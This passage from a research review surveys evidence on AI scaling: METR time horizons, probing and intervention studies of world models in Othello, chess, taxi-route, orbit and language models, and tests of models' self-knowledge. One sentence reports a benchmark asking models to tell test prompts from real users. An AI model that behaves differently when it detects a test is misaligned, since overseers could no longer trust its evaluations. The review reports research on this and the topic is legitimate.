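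The trend could also speed up. METR's study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). However, METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check the estimate, so it is a reason to widen the error bars in both directions.

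The best test of whether more compute still improves ability would be to train two models with the same recipe, one with ten times the compute of the other, and try both on tasks written after training. Developers seldom publish such comparisons. The next best evidence would be METR's doubling time on new tasks in 2027 and 2028. If it stays below about five months while training compute keeps quadrupling each year, the view that returns are running out will look wrong. If it rises well above seven months despite the same growth in compute, believers in scaling should concede that each increase in compute improves ability less than it used to. Neither result would show how much of the progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms.

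### Whether the ability is general

The time horizons come from tasks with checkable answers, but METR also tried tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI found a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the work its own employees assign to models.

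These results favour the sceptics, but the models are improving here too. On evaluation design, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Believers in scaling can argue that judgment is following the same path as programming, a year or two behind, though sceptics can reply that a design may meet a minimum standard and still be useless. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

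METR could settle much of this by repeating the experiment in 2028 without telling its staff which proposals came from models. If the staff chose to build the models' evaluations about as often as those of experienced colleagues, and the same happened in a few unrelated fields, that would be strong evidence that the gains carry over to work that computers can't check. If models could do months of programming by then but the staff still rejected nearly all of the models' proposals, scaling would have continued but produced a narrower ability than its supporters expected.

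## World models: what is found inside the networks

Time horizons measure what models can do, but they leave open how the models do it. A model might finish a long task by keeping track of the situation, or by applying many rules of thumb that happen to fit. To find out which, researchers look inside the network for a representation of the world that meets three conditions:

1. Researchers can read the state of the world off the network's internal activity.
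2. The network uses this information to produce its output.
3. The representation still works in new situations.

Some researchers count a representation as a world model if it meets conditions 1 and 2, as Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) do in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. Probes and interventions mainly test these two conditions, while studies of condition 3, such as those using taxi routes and planetary orbits, rely more on how models behave.

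### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The method comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc has to trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A reader given only a list of moves such as "F4" therefore has to follow the game to work out what colour each disc is now.

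In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million random but legal Othello games. Its input was only the sequence of moves, written as 60 arbitrary tokens, with no information about the rules or the board. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

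They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares. More flexible probes reduced this to 1.7 percent. The same flexible probes were wrong on about 26 percent of squares when applied to an untrained network, so their flexibility alone does not explain the lower error rate.

Finally, Li and colleagues changed the network's activity until the probe's output changed, for example from a white disc on E6 to a black one. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal elsewhere on the board. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game can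 reach, the average was 0.06. The network cannot have memorised what to do on those boards, so this is good evidence that it uses the represented board.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler code. The network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Using these labels, a linear probe correctly classified up to 99.6 percent of squares. They could then flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector (a list of numbers) to the activity at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

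Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rechecked these results by asking how well one could do without the network. Someone who knows who placed each disc, but ignores all the flips, gets about 80 percent of squares right. Garg calls such a score the floor, and measures a probe by how much of the remaining distance it covers:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (best possible score − floor)

The linear black-and-white probe scores 74 percent, below the floor, so it gives no evidence that the network represents a board. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe covers 92 percent of the distance from the floor to a perfect score, so it must be detecting the effect of the flips.

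The result also holds for larger networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. Given enough training games, all of them chose illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. Their internal activity was so similar that a simple mapping could match one model's with another's. But when the models had to produce two moves at a time, they made errors 3 to 6 percent of the time, so they were worse at looking ahead than at judging the present position.

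### One board or many local rules

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that Othello-GPT has a model of the game. Researchers who analysed the network in 2024 found many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One is roughly: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is often wrong, and later layers then have to correct the error. The researchers found no single procedure for flipping discs, and their best guess was that there isn't one. Some sceptics expect to find a similar "bag of heuristics" in language models.

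Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of a game, the network sometimes determines the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board first appears. It apparently has shortcuts for crowded boards. But when they altered the network's representation of the board late in the game, the predicted moves still changed correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network therefore uses this representation as well as the shortcuts.

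The best reply to the objection is that a network can use local rules and still represent a single board. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it can't replay sixty moves in sequence. It has to work out many squares in parallel, and a conventional program that did this would also look like a collection of local checks. Conditions 1 and 2 depend on whether the rules write their results in a common code that the rest of the network reads, and the interventions show that they do.

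The objection still has some force, because a collection of local rules can have gaps. Even after training on millions of games, Othello-GPT occasionally chooses an illegal move, which a short program that applied the rules of Othello would never do. Such gaps should cause the most errors in unusual situations, so the objection is about condition 3.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents the best future moves, and that its choice in some positions depends on those representations. Leela learned to win at chess rather than to predict text, but it is a transformer, like today's language models, so that design doesn't limit a network to rules of thumb.

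### Places and dates in models trained on ordinary text

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for representations of space and time in Llama-2, which was trained on ordinary text. They gave it the names of tens of thousands of places and historical figures, and trained linear probes to predict where each place is and when each person died from the model's internal activations. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that the probes achieved an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 for places and 0.79 to 0.84 for dates, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model".

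Barenholtz repeated the analysis with word vectors, fixed lists of numbers computed from how often words occur near each other. With these vectors, no network processes the name. He also tried vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name.

| What the probe reads | R² for latitude / longitude | Typical error | R² for year of death | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
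| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Word vectors do this well because places in one region share vocabulary. For instance, the vectors for names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred". Most of Llama-2's advantage over the word vectors comes from putting places in the right country. Knowing only the country would give a score of about 0.96. Within a country, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true latitudes is just 0.35, though this is higher than GloVe's 0.06.

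Garg used an even simpler floor, the letter combinations in the name, which scores 0.61 for places around the world. A probe that scores 0.91 covers (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 77 percent, of the distance from that floor to a perfect score. If the Wikipedia vectors serve as the floor, the probe of Llama-2-7B covers about half the distance. That is a harsh standard, because those vectors already specify which place the name refers to. For New York City, the floor is 0.33 and the published probes score 0.22 and 0.36, so they give no evidence of a street map.

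Llama-2 has a rough map that is clearly better than simple word associations, but the original scores made it look more detailed than it is. A believer in scaling can add that a map learned from word statistics is still a map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the geometry to simple correlations in text. In both word vectors and large models, these correlations make the months form a circle and geographic locations form a curved sheet. This result fits Sutskever's view that text is a projection of the world. It also means that finding a map doesn't show that the network has worked out anything beyond those correlations.

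Small models sometimes learn more than how often words and things occur together. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes networks that learned from speech to children, with separate tokens for the surroundings and for the words. At first, how well a network linked a word to the matching thing depended on how often the two occurred together, but later improvements no longer followed those counts.

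Whether a model uses its map is a separate question. Again using Gurnee and Tegmark's data, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curved shapes to Llama-2-7B's internal representations of time and space, then uses them to steer the model's behaviour. This is evidence for condition 2 in a model trained on ordinary text, although the model is old and small.

### Changing where an object is

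*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) examines how a small Llama 3.2 model represents scenes described in text, such as "The cup is above the table." Probes could identify the relation between two objects from the model's internal activity almost perfectly. In the few dimensions of that activity that carry these relations, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and adding "above" to "right" gave a direction within about 7 degrees of the one for "diagonally above and to the right". In the full activity, that angle was 67 degrees, so the geometry covers only a small part of what the network represents about the phrase.

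Tehenan and colleagues then asked the model where the object was, and added one of these directions to its activity just before it answered. The model named the new direction in all 100 trials for each of "above", "below" and "left", but in 79 of 100 for "right", 62 for "in front" and only 5 for "behind", or 74 percent overall. They suspect that phrases of several tokens, such as "in front of", are harder to steer.

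This is weaker evidence than the Othello edits. A push towards "above" just before the model answers might only make that word more likely, without moving anything in a represented scene. In Othello, changing one disc altered which moves were legal on other squares, and the network's predictions changed to match. A comparable test would move the cup and then pose a question whose answer depends on the cup's position but doesn't name it, such as what the cup would land on if it fell. The study also covers only stationary objects.

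### Maps that models hold but do not use

A network can also contain an accurate map without using it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave models a long list in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. As the list grew, the models' internal activity came to reflect the grid. The models could usually continue the list with a valid neighbour when it formed part of their own answer, but they often failed when it came in the user's message, although their internal map was just as good. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if researchers can decode it but the model doesn't use it.

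Lepori and colleagues also gave the models examples of a rule, such as going from each word to the one two steps down, and asked them to apply it to a new case. Open models were right only about 40 percent of the time on a 4-by-4 grid, and did worse on most others. Some exceeded 75 percent when the coordinates were written out, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had some success when the words lay along a line but failed on grids. Both are now well behind the leading models, and the researchers couldn't look inside either.

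In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues showed that the trouble lay partly in how the models were prompted. Before the question, they gave the models up to 32 worked examples, each with its own list and with the words (mostly fruits) in different places. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families. Probes could read the map equally well with and without the examples, but the examples changed how it was encoded, so a probe trained on the activity with them no longer worked on the activity without them.

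Matsutani and colleagues then erased the map from the models' activity. This did little more harm than erasing a random part of the same size when the prompt had no worked examples, but the difference was larger when examples were included, so the models were relying on the map more. A model that doesn't use its map may therefore only need examples of how the map applies to the task. People might also need an example or two to understand how a list of fruit relates to the question. Still, a probe's success is very weak evidence about condition 2 if a change in the prompt can make the same map useful or useless.

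### Correct answers from tangled networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. A network with such representations splits what should be one piece of knowledge into several disconnected copies and mixes these with unrelated knowledge, so that things that should be independent affect each other. Its outputs can still be excellent. The hypothesis concerns neural networks in general and challenges the belief that scaling improves representations along with scores.

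Route-finding networks provide some support. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to find paths through graphs of 100 points, with about 97 percent accuracy. If a network had a single representation of each situation, its activity should be nearly the same for two routes that are about to reach the same point and share a destination. The similarity averaged only 0.29, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 for unrelated cases. Training the network to predict four steps ahead raised the average to 0.44 but also encouraged shortcuts between unconnected points.

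Test scores can't detect this kind of tangle because, as *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out, two networks can give the same outputs and still respond differently when someone intervenes. The Othello edits partly check for it, since Li and colleagues counted every wrong move that followed an edit, including any caused by side effects. They found few, so that network's representation of the board can't be badly tangled. The evidence is much weaker for models trained on ordinary text. Tehenan and colleagues, for example, checked whether the answer named the new direction, but not whether the edit disturbed anything else.

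### What would move a sceptic

Suppose researchers describe an imaginary house to a leading model, including which rooms connect, who has which keys and where the dog is. They then edit the model's internal activity so that it represents the kitchen door as locked, though the text says it is open. A fair-minded sceptic should take the result seriously if

- a probe can tell which doors are locked in newly invented houses, and does much better than a floor computed from the wording
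- after the edit, the answers to several questions change together, such as how to get to the garden, whether the dog can reach its bowl and whom to ask for help, even though none of them mentions the door
- answers that don't depend on the door stay the same
- random edits of the same size don't have these effects
- the researchers wrote down the questions and the expected answers beforehand.

A model that had only learned which words go together might output "the door was locked", but it would probably get some of the consequences wrong.

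This is much harder than editing an Othello board. Only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can look inside most leading models. Othello has 64 squares with three possible states each, and a simple program can record the state of every square, but nobody can list everything that is true in a story. The relevant activity is also hard to isolate. Matsutani and colleagues were looking for a map with two to four dimensions among 2,560 or more, and had to repeat the erasure many times because traces remained elsewhere.

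Leading models also write out their reasoning. If a model has already written that the kitchen door is open, its answer may follow that note rather than the researchers' edit to its internal representation. Lepori and colleagues think written reasoning may give such models another way to represent a situation. If so, researchers would have to edit the notes as well.

A failed test would show little, because the researchers might have edited the wrong part of the network. A successful test would be strong evidence against the view that the model has only a bag of heuristics. But it would not be enough for Marcus, who doubts that such a representation stays reliable far from the training data.

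## World models: how they hold up in new situations

Researchers test condition 3 by checking whether a network's representation still works when the situation changes. Similarly, when a road closes, someone with a map of the city finds another way, while someone who has only memorised good routes gets lost. A network can make almost perfect predictions in familiar situations and still fail this test.

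### A taxi network and its impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The networks never saw the map, which has 4,580 intersections, but by the usual standards they learned it very well. Nearly 100 percent of the turns they predicted were legal, and a probe could usually identify the taxi's current intersection from their internal activity. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97 percent of the time.

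Making a legal next move is weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. In a simplified version of Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns until all are full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked further ahead. In a simple example, a car starts at corner 1 of a straight street with five corners, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east.

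- "East" and "east, east, west" both lead to corner 2, so a model with a map should continue them alike. If it allows "west, west" after one but not the other, it is treating one place as two.
- "East" leads to corner 2 and "east, east" to corner 3. The car can turn either way at both corners, so the next move can't tell them apart. But "west, west" is possible only from corner 3, and a model with a map should allow it only there.

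They called these two abilities compression and distinction. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing a network's turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Same place treated alike | Real differences found | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
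| Shortest, with varying traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes averaged about 40 tokens, so with 1 percent of turns replaced, about two thirds of the routes would have had no detour. That is close to the share that stayed valid, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by a network's routes, using real streets wherever they fitted. This map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added them to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

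But the map they displayed came from the network trained on random walks, which coped well with detours, so an incoherent map doesn't always cause failures in practice. That network was trained on much more varied routes than the shortest-route network, but it was also larger and had about 40 times as much training data, so we can't tell which difference helped most. A comparison of two Othello networks suggests that variety matters. One trained on artificial games played almost perfectly despite detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

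The distinction scores are also a little unfair to networks trained on shortest routes. A turn counted as allowed only if the network gave it a probability above 1 percent, and training on shortest routes can push legal but wasteful turns below that threshold. This doesn't explain the collapse under detours, where any valid route counted.

Large language models had similar trouble with puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it treated them alike only 21 percent of the time.

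### From Kepler to Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position because he knew its orbit was an ellipse. Isaac Newton explained the ellipse by a force, and his law also lets us answer questions that Kepler's geometry doesn't. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the planets' positions, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, which depends on the masses of the planet and its sun and the distance between them:

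F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

If the network already represented masses and distances, it should have needed few examples to learn to predict the force. Given the true force at 1 percent of the points in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on thousands of other solar systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. In five samples the program found five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple method given the true masses and positions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

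The small network was trained only on coordinates, whereas leading language models are trained on text that includes physics textbooks. The researchers also tested three large models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of those positions, with no hint that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models could surely have recited Newton's law. This was a small test of models that are now well out of date, so it is weak evidence about today's models.

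The reply also weakens Sutskever's detective argument, which says that good enough prediction leads a network to the causes behind its data. The orbit network is a fair test of that claim. Its predictions were already almost perfect, so a larger network could have gained little accuracy.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blamed the data format. The original study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't work out a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits, gave the network plain numbers, and added noise during training so that it learned to correct small errors.

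What the network then learned depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse off its activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force came out almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The reason is that, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

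With two positions, the network has to work out the acceleration, which is Newton's approach. With 100, it can fit an ellipse and extend it, which gives better predictions because noise affects it less.

So today's kind of network can represent Newton's force, which counts against the view that its design rules this out. But Liu and colleagues gave the network only two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. When the network had a long history, it learned Kepler's ellipse instead. They also probed only for the force and didn't test whether the network now learned new physics tasks more easily.

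### Chess against an opponent that wants illegal moves

Random detours may miss a network's worst gaps, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for them. They trained 24 small chess networks and had a program play White against each. On each turn, the program chose the legal move that gave the network's most likely illegal reply the highest probability. The program won as soon as the network played an illegal move.

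In ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest datasets played legally at least 99.7 percent of the time, but none of the 24 networks was reliable against the attack. The program beat those trained on 10 million random games at least 97 percent of the time. A network trained on 16 million human games lost just under 40 percent of its games when the openings came from its training data, but 86 percent after 60 random opening moves.

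More training data reliably made the networks harder to beat, as believers in scaling would expect. But, as Marcus would expect, the network that had looked safest became far less reliable in unfamiliar positions. Requiring every move to be legal is a harsh standard, though, because most people playing from a list of moves, without seeing a board, would also make mistakes against an opponent who knew exactly where they were unsure.

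Balogh and Jelasity also found that when the network played an illegal move, a probe could often recover the board from the network's activity accurately enough to rule that move out. Such a board resembles the inert maps that Lepori and colleagues described and differs from the one in Othello-GPT, where researchers changed the network's moves by editing the board. However, the chess probes read only the last layer, where a board might look unused even if it had guided the choice of move in earlier layers.

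### Simulating a household in words

Language models do much better when developers train them to predict the results of actions. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models predict exactly what a text-based simulation would report after an agent typed an action. Given three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 77 percent of the time in a simulated household and 73 percent in a science lab. A much smaller model, with 7 billion weights, reached 99.9 and 98.6 percent after training on about 40,000 recorded sessions from each simulation.

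Even a small error rate can ruin a long simulation. To check whether this happened, the researchers let agents complete tasks entirely inside the smaller model's predictions, then replayed their actions in the real simulation. In the household, the replayed actions succeeded 96 percent as often as actions the agents chose in the real simulation. The model also worked in rearranged rooms and new types of room. It had apparently learned how drawers and cupboards work in general, not just in the layouts it had seen.

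On a simulated shopping site, where a search can return almost anything, the figure was only 67 percent. The model also started with a full description of the household, including hidden objects, and the rules never changed. It did worse when agents behaved unlike GPT-4o, whose sessions had supplied the training data. Adding sessions from other agents helped, and in the science lab it raised the figure for a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, from 49 to 81 percent. As with the taxis, training apparently has to include the results of poor choices as well as good ones.

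### A theorem about capable agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent can't become generally capable without learning how its environment works, as some researchers have hoped it could. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other, and that its rules stay the same. It also assumes that the agent can pursue goals of up to n steps, with a chance of success at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

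Given these assumptions, anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot often has to open a sticky door. It can press button A and aim for the door to open on at most 30 of its next 100 tries, or press button B and aim for more than 30. A competent robot presses the button for the likelier outcome. An observer can estimate how often the door opens by changing the number 30 and noting where the robot switches buttons. The robot's choices must therefore contain this information, however its designers built or trained it.

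For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when n = 51 and 0.033 when n = 501. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and can't observe their whole environment.

Nobody has shown that today's language models meet the theorem's condition on success, so believers in scaling can't yet apply it to them. A model that completes half of a sample of long tasks may fail completely at others. In one experiment, Richens and colleagues did recover an accurate model of an environment from agents that failed some goals completely, but the environment had only 20 states.

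The theorem also offers the least assurance about rare events and changed environments, which matter most for this crux. For an event that happens once in a thousand tries, the same n and δ allow an error of almost seven in a thousand, so the agent could be badly wrong about it. The theorem assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, so it covers new goals in a familiar world but not a changed world. It also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan, and it doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. LeCun could accept the whole theorem, because he disputes which training produces a world model.

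### Where the leading models fail

When a model wrongly predicts a physical event, it may have misread the picture, lost track of what happened earlier, or misjudged what causes what. *DominoBench* (2026) tests multi-step physical reasoning from still images. A model that picks the wrong last domino may have misjudged a gap in the picture, forgotten which dominoes had already fallen, or not understood how dominoes topple.

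Recent papers on visual tests reach negative conclusions. *The Flip Test* (2026), from November, concludes that video world models fail to learn the state of the world, though these are a different kind of system from language models. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title about models that combine images and text, but it first appeared in March, before the current leading models were released.

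Models also fail on tasks given in words, where poor vision can't be the cause. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models run a simulated world. The models had to correctly update a record of the world as a story continued, and to predict what would happen from partial information. Their scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model was weakest at checking causal relations.

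Models also make mistakes when they write a world model as a program. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), models including GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs to represent simple games. Of 135 programs, 134 were valid, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version. Most of the errors were unnecessary additions. A program with an unnecessary rule may still predict well, so an exact match is a strict standard, but the rule could cause problems when the situation changes.

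Memory accounts for some failures. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did much better when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that language-based predictions get much less accurate the further ahead they go. But *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) finds that even small models keep track of where characters and objects are in natural stories better than people do.

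The most likely weak point in text is therefore working out which events lead to which others when nobody has laid out those links. That is a fault in the world model itself. For video, the evidence doesn't yet distinguish between the three explanations.

### A test of changed situations

A good test would use simulated towns that researchers create after the models' training ends. The towns would have ordinary physics, streets, a drawbridge, delivery vans and people with keys. Each model would run deliveries for several simulated days, once from written reports and once from video, with no tools except its own notes. People would do the same job with the same information.

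1. The researchers bring about the same situation through different histories and check that the model makes the same predictions. They then change one detail, such as whether the drawbridge is up, and check that only the relevant predictions change.
2. Halfway through, they close roads and change a few rules, and announce each change once.
3. A program searches for legal but awkward events that are especially likely to cause mistakes, for people as well as for models.
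4. After each failure, they repeat the task with a written description in place of the video, and then with an up-to-date list of where everything is. If the description fixes the mistake, the trouble was vision, and if the list does, it was memory. Mistakes that survive both are probably faults in the world model.

The main result would be how many extra mistakes each model makes after a change, compared with the number of extra mistakes people make. If two or three successive generations of models lose no more accuracy than people do on new towns and new kinds of change, sceptics who think the models rely on a bag of heuristics should give up that view. Marcus should also then accept that a network can stay reliable without built-in symbolic parts. LeCun would have to change his view only if the same held for the video version.

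If each generation instead does better in unchanged towns but loses as much accuracy as before when something changes, believers should concede that scaling is improving prediction but not the world model. Developers might also start training on simulated towns, which would remove the extra mistakes on this test but not elsewhere. To guard against that, the researchers would need to keep some kinds of change secret and set the next test in a hospital or on a farm.

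## Self-representation

An agent that delivers parcels in a strange town needs a map, but it also needs some information about itself, such as whether it can read a smudged address and whether it tends to forget the last parcel of the day. A language model might hold information about four different things:

- what it is, for example that it is a language model and roughly when its training ended
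- its abilities, or which tasks it can do
- its dispositions, or how it tends to behave
- its present internal state, for example which concepts are active in the network or how it is working out a sum.

A model might describe its own design perfectly but be unable to identify which sums it gets wrong, so a test of one kind of self-representation provides little evidence about the others.

Sceptics suspect that models imitate how people talk about themselves, so an accurate self-model would be good evidence for the supporters of scaling. David Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, treats robust self-models and world models as a challenge for the builders of language models. He thinks the main question is whether current models already have them, more than whether they could in principle. The tests below do not show whether a model is conscious.

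### What a model is and what it can do

In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of over 13,000 questions about a model's own nature and circumstances. Some require the model to recognise its own writing, and others to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user. All 16 models they tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, fell well short of the human baseline on some tasks.

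Those models are long out of date, but a much higher score now would be hard to interpret, because developers train models to state what they are. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own workings.

Abilities are harder to learn from a description. When a model forecasts its own success, it can be good at telling easy tasks from hard ones and still be badly overconfident. Suppose it passes half of 100 tasks, and beforehand gives itself a 90 percent chance on each task it will pass and 80 percent on each task it will fail. It has separated the tasks perfectly, but its average forecast is 85 percent when its success rate is 50 percent. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They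 Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most separated the tasks better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, but they were bad decisions because the forecasts were too optimistic. If a job pays a dollar for success and costs a dollar for failure, a forecast of an 80 percent chance of success implies an average gain of 60 cents. If the real chance is 40 percent, the model loses 20 cents on average.

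In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked models to predict whether they would find a question difficult, whether they would refuse to answer it and what associations they would produce. The models generally did poorly, and larger ones weren't consistently better. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* is more favourable, reporting that recent leading models can judge how far to trust their own knowledge and act on that judgment, though this depends on whether a question tests facts or reasoning and whether it is multiple choice.

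A model may forecast its own performance well without self-knowledge. Anyone who has seen METR's time horizons can predict that a model will do better on ten-minute tasks than on ten-hour ones. To check for self-knowledge, testers should ask an outsider to forecast the model's results from the same tasks and the same record of past results, and see whether the model's own forecasts are more accurate.

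### Habits that nobody described to the model

Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained one model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations, for example whether its answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better, so it apparently used information that wasn't in the records.

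*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that the first model could have simulated its answer, as people do when they predict whether they will like a dish by imagining the taste. A simulation uses information that outsiders lack, but it doesn't require a model to represent its own states. Models' ability to predict themselves was also narrow. It didn't extend to long outputs, and training a model to predict itself didn't improve its score on the Situational Awareness Dataset.

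One model can also predict another badly just because the two are very different. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared each model with others, including nearly identical ones. They asked 21 open models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities that the models assigned to the sentences. If a model could consult its own knowledge of language, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched another model's, but they didn't. Binder's models had practised predicting themselves and Song's hadn't, so the two results are compatible. Song's result does suggest that knowledge of a language isn't enough to give a model this ability.

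Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to have certain habits without describing those habits to them. Models that learned to make risky choices could then describe themselves as inclined to take risks. Song and colleagues cite another model that learned to write unsafe programs and then stated, "The code I write is insecure."

When a model trained on risky choices describes itself as a risk-taker, it may be showing self-knowledge, or the training might simply have made risk more prominent in everything it writes. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single direction in the network's activity captures the effect, which fits the second explanation. One check is to ask the model to describe someone else and see whether it describes that person as a risk-taker too.

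Plunkett and colleagues ran a test in 2025 that is harder to explain away, and Singh and colleagues credit it with strong controls. They trained models to weigh the features of each option by randomly chosen amounts, and the models could then report those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, general knowledge wouldn't have helped the models guess them. But the models might have stored facts about their habits during training and recalled those facts, rather than observing how they weighed the options.

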